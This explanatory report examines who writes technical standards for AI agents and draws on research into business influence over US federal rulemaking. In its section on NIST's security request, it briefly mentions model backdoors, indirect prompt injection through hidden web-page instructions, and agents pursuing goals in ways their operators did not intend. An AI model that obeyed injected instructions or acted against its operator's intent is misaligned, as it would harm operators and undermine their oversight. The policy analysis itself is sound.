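# Whose interests shape technical standards for AI agents

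## What are AI agent standards, and who writes them?

A technical standard is a published specification or guideline for products or organisations to follow, usually voluntary in form. Engineers and officials are now writing standards for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as using tools, sending messages or buying things, with some independence from the person who started them. The standards cover how an agent identifies itself, what it may do on someone's behalf, what record it leaves and who can refuse it access. Most of the work happens in five places: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols; the international bodies ISO and IEC; their European counterparts CEN and CENELEC; and the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group within the Linux Foundation.

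These venues do not share one definition of an agent. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), a proposed charter, defines an agent as autonomous, adaptive software that uses AI models to complete a specific task. The US government's definition, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), focuses more on an agent's components, typically at least one generative model and the software that equips it with tools. When the IETF charter was debated in Vienna in July 2026, one speaker complained that the term "agent" was very unclear, and another asked whether anyone could define it before defining the problems, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

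### What a standard settles on one business trip

An employee asks an agent to book and pay for a flight and two hotel nights. The agent searches, signs in to the firm's travel accounts, picks a room and pays with a company card. Then a colleague offers a spare bedroom, and the agent has to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. Engineers in Vienna used a very similar example because such a cancellation has to pass through several companies' systems, and the web's existing protocols do not handle it well.

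When a piece of software sends a request to the hotel's website, the site has to work out which agent it is and whom it acts for. An identity standard specifies what credential the agent presents and how much that credential reveals about the traveller. The Personal Agent Protocol, for example, is an open specification for dealings between people's own agents and companies. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes a software kit for it that gives the same person a different user ID at each company, so that no company learns who the person is elsewhere. NIST is working on identity too, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) is the second post in its series on agent identity, authentication and authorization. The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reviewed filings to NIST in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam,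 2026), which points out that whichever identity architecture NIST picks becomes the default that every other firm has to build against.

Another issue is what an agent has permission to do. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a blog post by an IETF participant, uses a restaurant booking to examine how an agent can use someone's credentials with another company's agent while learning as little as possible about that person. The makers of the Personal Agent Protocol say that companies today either block agents or let them log in to the customer's account with all the customer's powers. Their protocol adds levels of access between these two. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and accept a booking only with the user's approval.

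Payments raise the question of who must approve what. The IETF post calls for a human to confirm any charge, but it also raises the problem of prompt fatigue, where people who get constant requests approve them without reading. In the kit that Charles describes, the company proposes a consequential action as a numbered revision and the person approves that exact revision, so consent to one version does not apply to another. If the agent books the wrong week, contract and consumer law will decide who loses the money, but the standard will have determined what evidence of consent exists.

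That evidence depends on logging. An IETF agenda for a November 2026 session in San Francisco, on whether to start work on audit records for agents, lists "Logging vs Auditing" and privacy among its topics. A record of what an agent did is of limited use to a hotel with an unpaid bill unless it also helps the hotel find someone answerable for the agent. Naveed Ihsanullah argued in Vienna that because sessions end and credentials expire, an audit trail is worth building only if someone can later identify who was responsible for the agent. He said that none of the credentials under discussion names a lasting owner.

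Last, someone may want to refuse the agent altogether. The Personal Agent Protocol lets a company set its service to "Blocked" and lets the user withhold approval. It gives no such option to anyone else, such as a receptionist who spends the morning fixing a double booking or a guesthouse that never adopted the protocol.

### Who is who, and two kinds of bias

A developer is an organisation that builds the AI model or the agent product, such as the company that built the travel agent. A deployer is an organisation that puts an agent to work, such as the employer in this example, or a bank, hospital, school or shop. An affected party bears the effects of an agent without having built or deployed it. Examples are the receptionist, the guesthouse owner whose site the agent visits, and a customer whose refund an agent refuses.

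One organisation can hold several of these roles. An airline that builds its own booking assistant is both developer and deployer, and it is also an affected party when other people's agents visit its website. Counts of who takes part in a standards process can therefore depend on how such organisations are classified.

Participation bias is a systematic difference between the people who take part in a process and the people its outcome affects. The process for writing an identity standard has this bias if forty security vendors comment and no guesthouse owners do. Influence bias is a systematic difference in how often different participants' requests change the outcome. It can exist even when attendance is good, since many guesthouse owners might ask for a cheap way to block agents and the drafters might still adopt the vendors' requests far more often. An attendance list is evidence only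 about participation. Evidence about influence requires comparing what each group asked for with the final text, which is much more work, so it is rarer.

Uneven attendance at standards meetings does not by itself prove that a standard is biased. A vendor that sells booking software to hotels has a commercial reason to ask for what hotels want. One has to check case by case how far this indirect representation extends, and whether it includes people who are nobody's customer.

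### How each venue makes a decision

NIST's own staff write its guidance. The agency usually publishes a question or a draft, takes comments from anyone who sends them, and then decides the final wording alone. For agent security it began with a request for information (RFI), which proposes no rule and doesn't oblige the agency to answer the comments it receives. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, issued the request in January 2026. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes CAISI as the government's primary point of contact for industry on testing and research into commercial AI systems. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. *'We are getting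 a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) covers that change at NASA, and *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) covers it at the defence department. CAISSI's October guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. It mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but adds that the practices may also apply to deployers.

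The IETF has no corporate members and takes no formal votes. People attend as individuals, though they give their affiliation at the microphone, and a group moves forward on "rough consensus", which its chairs declare once they judge that the group has dealt with the serious objections. In Vienna, participants considered whether to charter a working group on agent communication. A show of hands went 154 to 51 in favour of forming a group with the draft charter, and 124 to 38 against the charter's initial scope. Neither count was binding, and the chairs took both to the mailing list, where the IETF confirms consensus. People who cannot travel to Vienna can therefore still object afterwards, though this is harder for those who cannot follow a technical mailing list for months.

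The work is also split among several groups. IETF slides from the same meeting assigned agent identity to one working group (WIMSE), authorization to another (OAuth), and agent discovery to a third that did not yet exist (DAWN). The slides left the two best-known agent protocols to the Linux Foundation: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to one another. The Vienna group could coordinate with these venues but had no power to direct them. A hotel association that cared about every step of the business trip would need a representative in each venue.

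SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, gives one vote to each participating national standards body. A draft international standard passes when at least two-thirds of the participating bodies that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A hospital or consumer group that wants a say normally joins its national committee, which settles the country's position before the international ballot, so other countries may never hear an argument that lost at the national stage.

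CEN and CENELEC also work through national delegations, with votes weighted by country. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts standards that the European Commission has requested to support the EU's AI Act. Unlike the others, these standards can gain legal effect. If the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

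The Agentic AI Foundation was founded in December 2025 and had 305 paying members, in tiers, by October 2026. It tells prospective members that they can "directly shape emerging standards" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its governing bodies include a Governing Board and a Technical Advisory Council (Gilbert, *Announcing the winners of the first AAIF Annual Technical Excellence Awards*). Because its protocols are open source, outsiders can propose changes without joining, but each project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. NIST, which collects public comments on agent standards, recently became an associate member of the foundation, an industry body that publishes some of those standards.

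### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which groups the US government's work on agent standards into three pillars. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the initiative aims to let people adopt agents with confidence, to have agents work securely and with one another, and to keep the United States' technological lead.

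Under the standards pillar of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency hosts technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines "to inform industry-led standardization". This pillar also covers American leadership in international standards bodies. Under the protocols pillar, which NIST calls "community-led", the agency tries to remove barriers between agent protocols, and the National Science Foundation invests in the security of open-source projects. The research pillar covers agent security and identity, including security evaluations that should help consumers compare products.

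"Industry-led" means that companies write the standards, while the government convenes, advises and pays for research. There is a serious argument for this arrangement: the firms that build agents can put a standard into practice, and they know which requirements will break a product. Standards bodies can produce documents that nobody implements. At the Vienna meeting, 137 people said they would write or review drafts and 17 said they would not. Only 42 said they would implement the resulting protocols, while 28 said they would not and 40 had no opinion. One participant, Eliot Lear, reminded the room of an earlier IETF framework that had arguably never been used. According to the IETF post, a specification agreed among many vendors also usually spreads further than one vendor's own design.

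The phrase leaves open which part of industry is to lead. A bank that deploys agents is as much a part of industry as the company that sells them, yet the two can want opposite things on, for example, who keeps the logs and who pays to store them. NIST offered several ways to take part: the RFI, a concept paper on agent identity with comments due by 2 April, and listening sessions for each sector from April onwards. The sessions were to cover barriers to AI adoption, a topic that suits a deployer that wants to use agents but faces obstacles. It suits a patient or a guesthouse owner less well, since they may not want to adopt anything and may care mainly about what someone else's agent can do to them.

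### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Who writes these standards matters because, as Wallsten and Oh Lam argue, firms will not be able to ignore them for long, even if they are formally voluntary. They expect a published NIST standard on agents to become the benchmark for reasonable diligence in negligence cases and to be used in federal procurement and insurance underwriting. This is a forecast for agents, but some of these routes are already well established for older standards.

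Procurement has the clearest precedent for making a voluntary standard binding. US defence contracts require suppliers that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information to implement the security requirements in NIST's Special Publication 800-171, which do not bind private companies on their own. An agency could write an agent standard into its purchasing terms in the same way.

Private contracts can also make a standard binding without any government involvement. The major card networks created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and a shop that wants to take cards agrees to follow it in its contract with the bank that processes its payments. A small hotel has no practical way to negotiate those terms. If card networks or booking platforms adopt rules for payments by agents, contracts could bind the hotel to those rules in the same way, though this is a prediction.

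Insurance is a weaker case. Insurers that sell cyber cover ask applicants about particular controls, such as multi-factor authentication, so security practice already affects who gets cover and at what price. It is less certain that they will ask whether applicants conform to an agent standard.

In negligence law, American courts commonly admit industry standards as evidence of reasonable care without treating them as conclusive. In the best-known case on this limit, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios to warn them of a storm lost their barges, and Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may lag behind what care requires. Some legislatures have given standards more weight. A 2018 Ohio law offers a defence in data-breach suits to businesses whose security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Wallsten and Oh Lam's forecast plausibly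 extends this pattern to agents. That would disadvantage some people harmed by agents, who might find that the defendant's best evidence is its compliance with a standard they had no part in writing.

The European route is the only one of the five with its legal effect written into an AI statute. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, high-risk systems that follow harmonised standards are presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. A company may ignore the standards, but it must then prove compliance itself. How much this will matter for agents is less certain. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that decides who gets a place on a vocational course could well be high-risk, while one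 that books business trips probably would not be. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The presumption shifts some power from legislators to committees. Parliament and the member states agreed the Act's requirements in general terms, and the delegations in JTC 21 work out what meeting them involves in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that wide discretion for providers and industry's involvement in setting the standards could together weaken the Act's constraints on agents.

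## Who comments on federal rules, and whose comments change them?

The most detailed measurements of participation and influence come from US federal rulemaking, in which agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) write binding regulations. Agent standards are not binding in that way, but NIST uses a similar process of drafts and comments. Researchers can study influence in federal rulemaking because agencies publish the draft, the comments and the final text of each rule.

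The usual process for making federal rules is called notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule with a preamble that explains its reasons. The agency must consider substantive comments, and courts can overturn the rule if it doesn't, but it doesn't have to do what commenters ask. Yackee (2019) points out in a research review, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, that current law lets the public participate but doesn't guarantee it any influence.

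### Who writes in

Businesses send most of the comments on an ordinary rule. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business interests wrote more than 57% of those comments and public interest groups wrote 6%, as Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) report in *Rulemaking in the Shade*.

Wagner and colleagues found a wider gap in their own study of 90 highly technical EPA rules on toxic air pollution, each of which set emission limits for one industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. Industry commented on every rule and wrote 81% of the comments. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules, and averaged 2.4 comments per rule against industry's 35. The researchers attribute much of this gap to the effort it takes to understand a long engineering document well enough to comment usefully,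 which even an expert campaign group can do for only a few rules. A group that misses the comment period also generally loses its right to challenge the rule in court.

On some rules, individuals send more comments than companies, but their letters are much shorter. *Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,621 letters on 25 SEC rules about corporate governance. Individuals wrote 4,122 of them, averaging 368 words, and listed companies wrote 327, averaging 2,186 words. *Who Gets a Seat at the Table?* (Guseva, Hutton and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 453 SEC rules proposed between 1995 and 2024. Small investors sent the most comments, while institutions sent detailed ones and met officials in person.

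Organised campaigns produce the most comments. According to The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, the Federal Communications Commission received over 20 million comments, many of them fake, when it revisited its net neutrality rules in 2017. The essay argues that agencies should take such expressions of opinion more seriously. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure*, part of a 2021 dissertation, traced mass comments to their organisers and found that 100 organisations had mobilised over 80% of the comments. Most of these organisers were public interest groups, and they concentrated on a small portion of policies. Dull technical rules rarely get this kind of attention.

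Campaign letters also differ from companies' comments in content. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found individuals tended to send mass comments with little new or specific information, while organised interests sent enormous comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" in case of a later lawsuit.

None of these counts can separate the effect of money from the effect of a rule's subject. Banks may comment on banking rules more than charities do because the rules are about banks. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* by comparing organisations of the same kind. They collected all 264,709 comments on 239 rulemakings under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis, and traced the lobbying of over 6,000 organisations. They set aside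 letters from individuals because an organisation almost always organises the form letters among them and also sends its own technical comment.

To measure wealth, they matched 5,869 of the commenting organisations to financial records, using stock market value for listed companies, assets for banks and credit unions, and tax filings for non-profits. The same databases covered similar organisations that had not commented, which gave them a comparison group.

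Within every type of organization, those that commented had more assets on average than those that did not. Non-profits that commented averaged about $98 million in assets, compared with $9 million for those that did not. For credit unions the figures were $675 million and $183 million, and for industry associations $9 million and $2 million. Banks that commented had over three times the average assets of banks that did not.

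Profit motive mattered as well as size. Some 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one Dodd-Frank rule, compared with 2% of credit unions. The paper's model predicts that a commercial bank with about $1 billion in assets has a 29% chance of commenting, compared with 12% for a non-profit savings association of the same size. Wealth has a smaller effect among listed companies, whose predicted chance of commenting rises only from about 7% at a market value of $1 billion to about 14% at $1 trillion.

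### How to tell whether a comment worked

Yackee and Yackee found that business comments influenced the content of final rules and that other comments did not. The influence of business also grew as its share of the comments rose. In a related study of 40 rules, which Yackee describes in her review, people read each comment alongside the draft and final rules. They coded which way the rule had moved and whether the agency had made the main changes commenters requested. This method shows the direction of a change, but a rule can move the way business wanted for reasons unrelated to business comments.

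Wagner and colleagues relied on the EPA's own account of its decisions in the preamble to each final rule, which lists the significant comments and the agency's responses. Law students coded whether each response weakened the rule, strengthened it or did neither. Comments raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes on an average of 13. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule.

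Part of that imbalance reflects who wrote in. But the EPA also turned down a larger share of requests to strengthen a rule (more than half) than of requests to weaken one (about a third). The imbalance reflects influence bias as well as participation bias, because this gap remains after allowing for the number of requests on each side.

The paper reports several limitations. EPA preambles generally do not name industry commenters, so the study assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry and requests to strengthen it came from public interest groups. The coders often disagreed. On changes that favoured public interest groups, the reliability score fell to 0.36, below the study's benchmark of 0.75. The study also could not reliably distinguish large changes from small ones.

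The gap could also have explanations other than favouritism. Wagner and colleagues suggest that public interest groups may have asked for more ambitious changes. Removing a requirement late in the process is also less legally risky for an agency than adding one, because opponents of an addition can complain that they had no warning.

### Money, expertise and shared text

Carpenter and colleagues used a computer to split each comment, proposed rule and final rule into ten-word phrases and find those that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Phrases that long rarely match by chance, and excluding the proposal's text removes passages the commenter had merely quoted from it. The researchers scored each comment's lobbying success by the number of words in its matching phrases.

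They checked this measure by reading the comments that scored highest. The top one came from the law firm White & Case, which wrote to the SEC about a whistleblower rule on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Verizon and others. Its lawyers attached a marked-up copy of the proposed rule, and the SEC adopted several of their edits. Another high-scoring comment came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group that wanted restrictions on banks' investments to cover their top employees' investments too. The SEC made that change. A group with no corporate backing can therefore succeed if it writes comments that officials can use.

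Overall, though, success rose with wealth among banks and listed companies. The pattern was less clear for non-profits.

Richer companies may do better because their comments are more sophisticated. The study measured sophistication by counting a comment's legal citations and the terms it shared with a 5,260-entry dictionary of finance and banking. Nearly every comment from a company worth over $50 billion contained more than 100 of these terms. Ten more technical terms were associated with about one more word of text shared between the comment and the final rule, and each additional legal citation with about 14 more words.

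They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between wealth and success runs through sophistication. The method splits the total effect of one thing on another into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

The indirect effect is the part of wealth's effect on success that passes through an intermediate step, called a mediator. One model predicts the mediator from wealth, for example how much more technical a comment becomes as the company's market value rises. A second model predicts success from both wealth and the mediator. The researchers combine the two models to estimate how much more successful a company would be if its comment were as technical as a richer company's but its own wealth stayed the same.

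Carpenter and colleagues ran this analysis only on listed companies, where the link between wealth and success was strongest. They tested four mediators one at a time: campaign donations, declared lobbying spending, technical language and legal citations. Technical language and legal citations each explained a statistically significant part of the link, and technical language explained the larger share. Donations and lobbying spending explained little, and neither estimate was significant.

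The authors' interpretation is that money pays for experts, who write comments that change policy documents. They infer that limits on campaign donations would do little to reduce this inequality, and that subsidised legal and technical help for poorer groups might do more.

These data give no evidence that groups have more influence when they represent more people, which might have explained why rich organisations succeed. Non-profits with more volunteers were no more likely to comment, and had no more success when they did. The number of volunteers is an imperfect stand-in for the number of members, since a consumer association may have many subscribers and few volunteers.

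### What shared text can and cannot prove

A match between a comment and a final rule does not prove that the comment caused the change. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the agency and the commenter may both have copied a third source. Their measure also covers the preamble, where officials may repeat a commenter's words while explaining why they disagree. Du and colleagues raise this objection to another study that relied on textual similarity, arguing that the similarity shows the agency paid attention to a firm but not that it adopted what the firm wanted.

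Comment length could also explain some of the correlation between sophistication and success, because longer comments contain more technical terms and more ten-word phrases that might match the final rule.

Treating the mediation result as causal requires the even stronger assumptions that wealth causes success and that no other pathway connects them. Carpenter and colleagues say these assumptions are unlikely to hold because the four mediators affect one another and the analysis may omit something important. Yackee makes a similar point about the whole field, where most quantitative work observes patterns in existing records and very little is experimental.

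### Small banks and debit card fees

When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the customer's bank. Section 1075 of the Dodd-Frank Act limited these fees but exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so in principle the limits would not affect small banks.

Small banks objected to the price limit even though the law exempted them, as Carpenter and colleagues recount. They depend more on fee income than large banks do and lack the scale to cut their costs, and a limit on the largest banks could become the norm for the whole market. The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade association, therefore asked the Federal Reserve to make the card networks set two fee schedules, with exempt banks keeping the existing market rates. The Federal Reserve did not do this.

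While Federal Reserve officials were developing the rule, they held several individual meetings with large banks, including Bank of America, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo, but none with a small bank. They also met less often with the small banks' associations than with associations that large banks dominate. Carpenter and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the refusal. A single case cannot show that more meetings would have changed the outcome, and the Federal Reserve may have had other reasons to refuse.

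The exemption determined what the law required of small banks, but not the prices in a market they shared with much larger competitors. Similarly, a standard on agent payments could affect a small hotel that has no duty to follow it.

### Evidence that wealth does not always win

Studies of the SEC have reached different conclusions about whether money helps commenters influence rules. Steven Rashin, a co-author of the Dodd-Frank study, examined thousands of comments on SEC rules in *Essays on Private Influence on the Policymaking Process* (2020). According to Carpenter and colleagues' summary, he found no apparent correlation between an organisation's resources and its ability to secure policy changes. Ban and You concluded in a 2019 study of SEC rules under Dodd-Frank that the agency was more likely to cite organisations by name if they devoted more resources to lobbying. Both findings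 can be true, because an agency can cite an organisation without making the changes it requested.

Poorer groups may also do better when they join forces. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies are especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions of organisationally diverse groups, according to the introduction to Niskanen Center's podcast interview *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. Carpenter and colleagues add, from the same research, that only certain coalitions appear to have influence, including those with more resources. A coalition of hotel owners, disability groups and consumer advocates might therefore carry more weight than any one of them, but it would still need money to draft its comments.

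It is less clear whether pressure campaigns work. In *Policy Influence*, another chapter of the 2021 dissertation, Judge-Lord coded by hand whether lobbying coalitions got what they wanted. Coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress. But legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public interest coalitions ran most of the campaigns. Judge-Lord also suggests that groups decide whether to campaign partly based on how likely they think they are to succeed, which makes it hard to isolate the campaign's effect.

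The number of comments seems to matter little. Guseva and colleagues conclude that outcomes at the SEC depend on who participates and how sophisticated their participation is, not on how many comments are sent. Du and colleagues left more than 400,000 form letters, almost all favouring shareholders, out of their main analysis. When they checked these letters separately, they found that the SEC had cited 13% of them, compared with 23% of the unique letters.

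Personal connections may matter less than one would expect. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) found no link between lobbying success and hiring "revolving-door" lobbyists, who have worked in government. This fits Carpenter and colleagues' finding about expertise, although both teams measured success by shared text, so both results are subject to that measure's faults.

Businesses can strongly influence a regulator without achieving what political scientists call capture, where an industry in effect controls its regulator. Yackee draws this distinction from her study of 36 Department of Transportation rules. Businesses took part at a high rate and appeared to influence some rules, but they did not dominate. She thinks state and local officials may have helped prevent that by giving the agency another source of information.

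### Do better comments deserve more weight?

An agency that listens more to informed comments is partly doing its job. Congress gives rulemaking to agencies to use their expertise, and officials often need facts that only the regulated companies have. An EPA official quoted by Wagner and colleagues said that without early help from industry, the agency would be writing "ridiculous" rules out of textbooks. If a rich company's comment succeeds because it contains better data, the rule may be better.

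An agency might also listen to comments for reasons other than their quality. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) ask why regulators, who do not face re-election, would respond to comments at all. One answer is that commenters can sue. Industry groups have persuaded courts to throw out several SEC rules, including one on share buybacks in 2023, and an agency may prefer to satisfy a company that can afford a lawsuit.

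Du and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations. They identified 49 material changes between the proposed and final versions of their 25 SEC rules. For each change, they recorded which letters the SEC cited in discussing it and whether the change went the way each cited letter wanted. This is a more direct measure than counting shared words because it shows whether the SEC sided with the commenter. They also had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, score each letter's sophistication from 1 to 10.

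The SEC cited a larger share of letters from groups that wrote more sophisticated ones. Legal consulting firms wrote the most sophisticated letters, with an average score of 8.2, and the SEC cited 71% of them. Listed companies averaged 7.1, and the SEC cited 61% of their letters. Individuals averaged 3.4, and the SEC cited 7% of theirs.

The listed companies nevertheless won more changes than the quality of their letters would predict. A letter from a listed company gained about 0.35 more favourable changes, net of unfavourable ones, than a letter from an academic, a difference of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. The advantage remained with or without controls for length and sophistication. The authors infer that the SEC gives some commenters more weight because of their identity and resources, including their ability to go to court. However, the controls depend on the accuracy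 of GPT-4's scores, and companies may know things that a general rating of expertise misses.

The winning requests may also not have been good for the companies that made them. About 96% of listed companies' letters took management's side, for example by asking for less oversight of executives' decisions. When the SEC made a change that favored management and cited a company's letter in support, that company's shares fell by 0.72% against the market over three days, while shares in companies whose letters had no such success rose by 0.68%. Du and colleagues conclude that managers used the comment process to protect themselves at their shareholders' expense.

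This test is hard to apply to other subjects, because governance rules set managers against owners in a way that air pollution limits do not. But in any field, a company's comment gives the view of whichever part of the company wrote it. A bank's legal department might write its letter on agent logging and leave out what the branch staff who work with the agent would have asked for.

*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found that when firms and retail investors wanted opposite things, the outcome was about 4.4 percentage points less likely to match the investors' views. It also found that when experts and retail investors disagreed, both lost influence and firms gained it.

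### Contact outside the comment period

Comments are the easiest part of lobbying to count, but much of the contact happens outside the comment process. Wagner and colleagues used the EPA's logs to reconstruct what happened before each air toxics proposal appeared. At this stage, the agency had an average of 178 contacts per rule with outside groups. Industry accounted for about 170, roughly half of them informal contacts such as meetings, calls and letters, and half correspondence over formal requests for information. State regulators accounted for nine. Public interest groups averaged 0.7, so on many rules they had no contact at all. The EPA had no duty to log these contacts, so the true totals may be higher.

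Early contact with an agency can also stop it from proposing a rule. Yackee surveyed people who had lobbied the Department of Transportation before it published its drafts, and found signs that lobbying helped shape proposals and also signs of "agenda blocking". Comparing proposed and final texts cannot detect a rule that an agency dropped before proposing it.

Libgober (2023) criticises research on comments for leaving out the meetings between firms and agencies, which many people suspect matter more. Studies generally find that comments predict changes, particularly when the sender has more resources. The CLS Blue Sky Blog analysis does cover meetings with SEC officials. Firms that had them were roughly 7.2 percentage points more likely to see their views reflected in the proposed rule.

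Some of this activity never appears in lobbying records either. Libgober and Carpenter (2024), in *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, explain that exceptions in the disclosure law let many powerful advocates describe their work as legal practice. This weakens the Dodd-Frank finding that declared lobbying spending explained little of rich companies' success, because a company that sends its lawyers to see a regulator may not have declared the cost. Carpenter and colleagues also note that political spending could still have large effects before an agency publishes its draft.

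Interest groups can also lobby the White House late in the process, when the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget, reviews significant rules before agencies finalise them. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to them. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. The study compared each rule's text before and after review, which doesn't show who benefited from the changes. The Center for Progressive Reform, the advocacy group that published *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, made its own count of meetings at the office and put industry's share at 65% and that of public interest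 groups at 12%.

Rules often change after they are final. The EPA revised about 70% of the air toxics rules at least once, and most revisions involved no new round of comments. Public interest groups came closer to matching industry's participation at this stage. Of the 20 petitions and lawsuits that Wagner and colleagues could trace, industry filed nine, public interest groups filed four, and seven came from both.

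Most of these omissions suggest that studies of comments understate the influence of business. But an agency that expects industry pressure might propose a stricter rule than it wants and then weaken it as planned, which would make the comments seem more effective than they were. Du and colleagues reject this explanation for the SEC rules they studied, arguing that share prices would not have moved when the final rule came out if investors had expected a planned retreat. Wagner and colleagues leave the possibility open for the EPA.

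### From binding rules to voluntary guidance

All of this evidence concerns rules with the force of law, whereas NIST's documents on agents are guidance. Yackee notes that political scientists have almost never studied agencies' guidance documents empirically, and that nobody has a definitive count of them. She lists the effect of lobbying on guidance as a question for future research.

The difference between voluntary guidelines and binding rules probably affects some sources of influence more than others. It is harder to sue over a guideline, so the threat of a lawsuit should count for less. But the duty to respond to substantive comments, which protects small commenters as well as large ones, doesn't apply to guidelines either, so officials can leave a guesthouse owner's letter unanswered without legal risk.

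Expert comments can affect a standard even when officials have no legal duty to consider them. An official drafting a standard on agent identity has to know how credentials expire and what breaks when they do, and will use a comment that explains this. The companies that build agents are in the best position to write one.

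## Who answered when NIST asked about AI agents?

NIST's first formal request for views on AI agents created a public record of who responds when the agency begins work on agent standards. CAISI published the request for information on 8 January 2026, under docket number NIST-2025-0035, and took comments until 9 March. Anyone could reply through regulations.gov, the federal government's comment website, where NIST promised to post every relevant comment unedited.

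### What NIST asked, and of whom

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invites replies from stakeholders, "particularly AI agent developers, deployers, and computer security researchers". Its press notice, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, mentions industry, academia and the security community. Neither document names consumers, workers or website owners among those whose views NIST wants, though they were free to reply. NIST's legal remit partly explains this choice of audience, since the request cites the agency's function of helping industry improve product quality.

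The request contains 24 lettered questions under five headings: threats to agents, securing them, assessing their security, limiting and monitoring what they can reach, and other research and policy issues. Some of these questions matter to a hotel and its guests, such as those about human approval for consequential actions and how far people can undo what an agent has done.

NIST's request focused narrowly on new security risks that come from the machine learning model inside an agent. An attacker might plant a backdoor in the model, or hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A model that nobody has tampered with might also threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, for example by pursuing its goal in a way its operator did not intend. NIST said it was not seeking general comments on chatbots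 or on criminals who use agents to carry out cyberattacks.

This security framing left out much of what agents do to other people. Agents' duplicate bookings, for example, may raise a guesthouse's staffing costs without creating any security problem. NIST did not ask who should pay when an agent makes a mistake, whether disabled people can use the approval screens, or whether a customer can insist on dealing with a human. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), from a little-known group, calls the security framing "dangerously incomplete" because a technically secure agent can still behave in ways that cause serious harm. NIST had practical reasons to keep the scope narrow, since CAISI's technical staff study agent security and broad questions tend to attract unusable answers. But the narrow scope also gave organisations without security staff little to write about.

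Question 4(c) did cover affected parties. It asks how people manage the risks when agents interact with counterparties, including "humans who are not using the AI agent system directly". But it was not among the nine questions NIST prioritized for respondents with limited time.

Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed the docket for the Technology Policy Institute, linking to filings from 71 organisations and projects and recording which questions each one addressed. They list 10 of the 71 as specifically covering question 4(c), compared with 22 for 4(a), a priority question about restricting what an agent can reach. Both counts are probably too low because many filers cited only whole headings. Some of the ten may also have written about the other counterparties in 4(c), such as websites, machinery and other agents.

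### How many comments arrived

The docket numbers suggest that NIST received more than 500 submissions. Among the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam link to, the lowest number is 0012 and the highest is 0535. Regulations.gov generally numbers items in sequence, starting with the agency's own notice, but the sequence can have gaps, so the number of comments could be somewhat below 535. It could also be higher if NIST posted more comments later.

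Wallsten and Oh Lam judged over 80 comments, about 15% of the submissions, to be "substantive", but they do not explain their test. If it favoured length or technical detail, it would have favoured organisations with specialist staff. A nurse's half-page account of an agent that deleted a ward's rota might fail such a test and still be useful to NIST.

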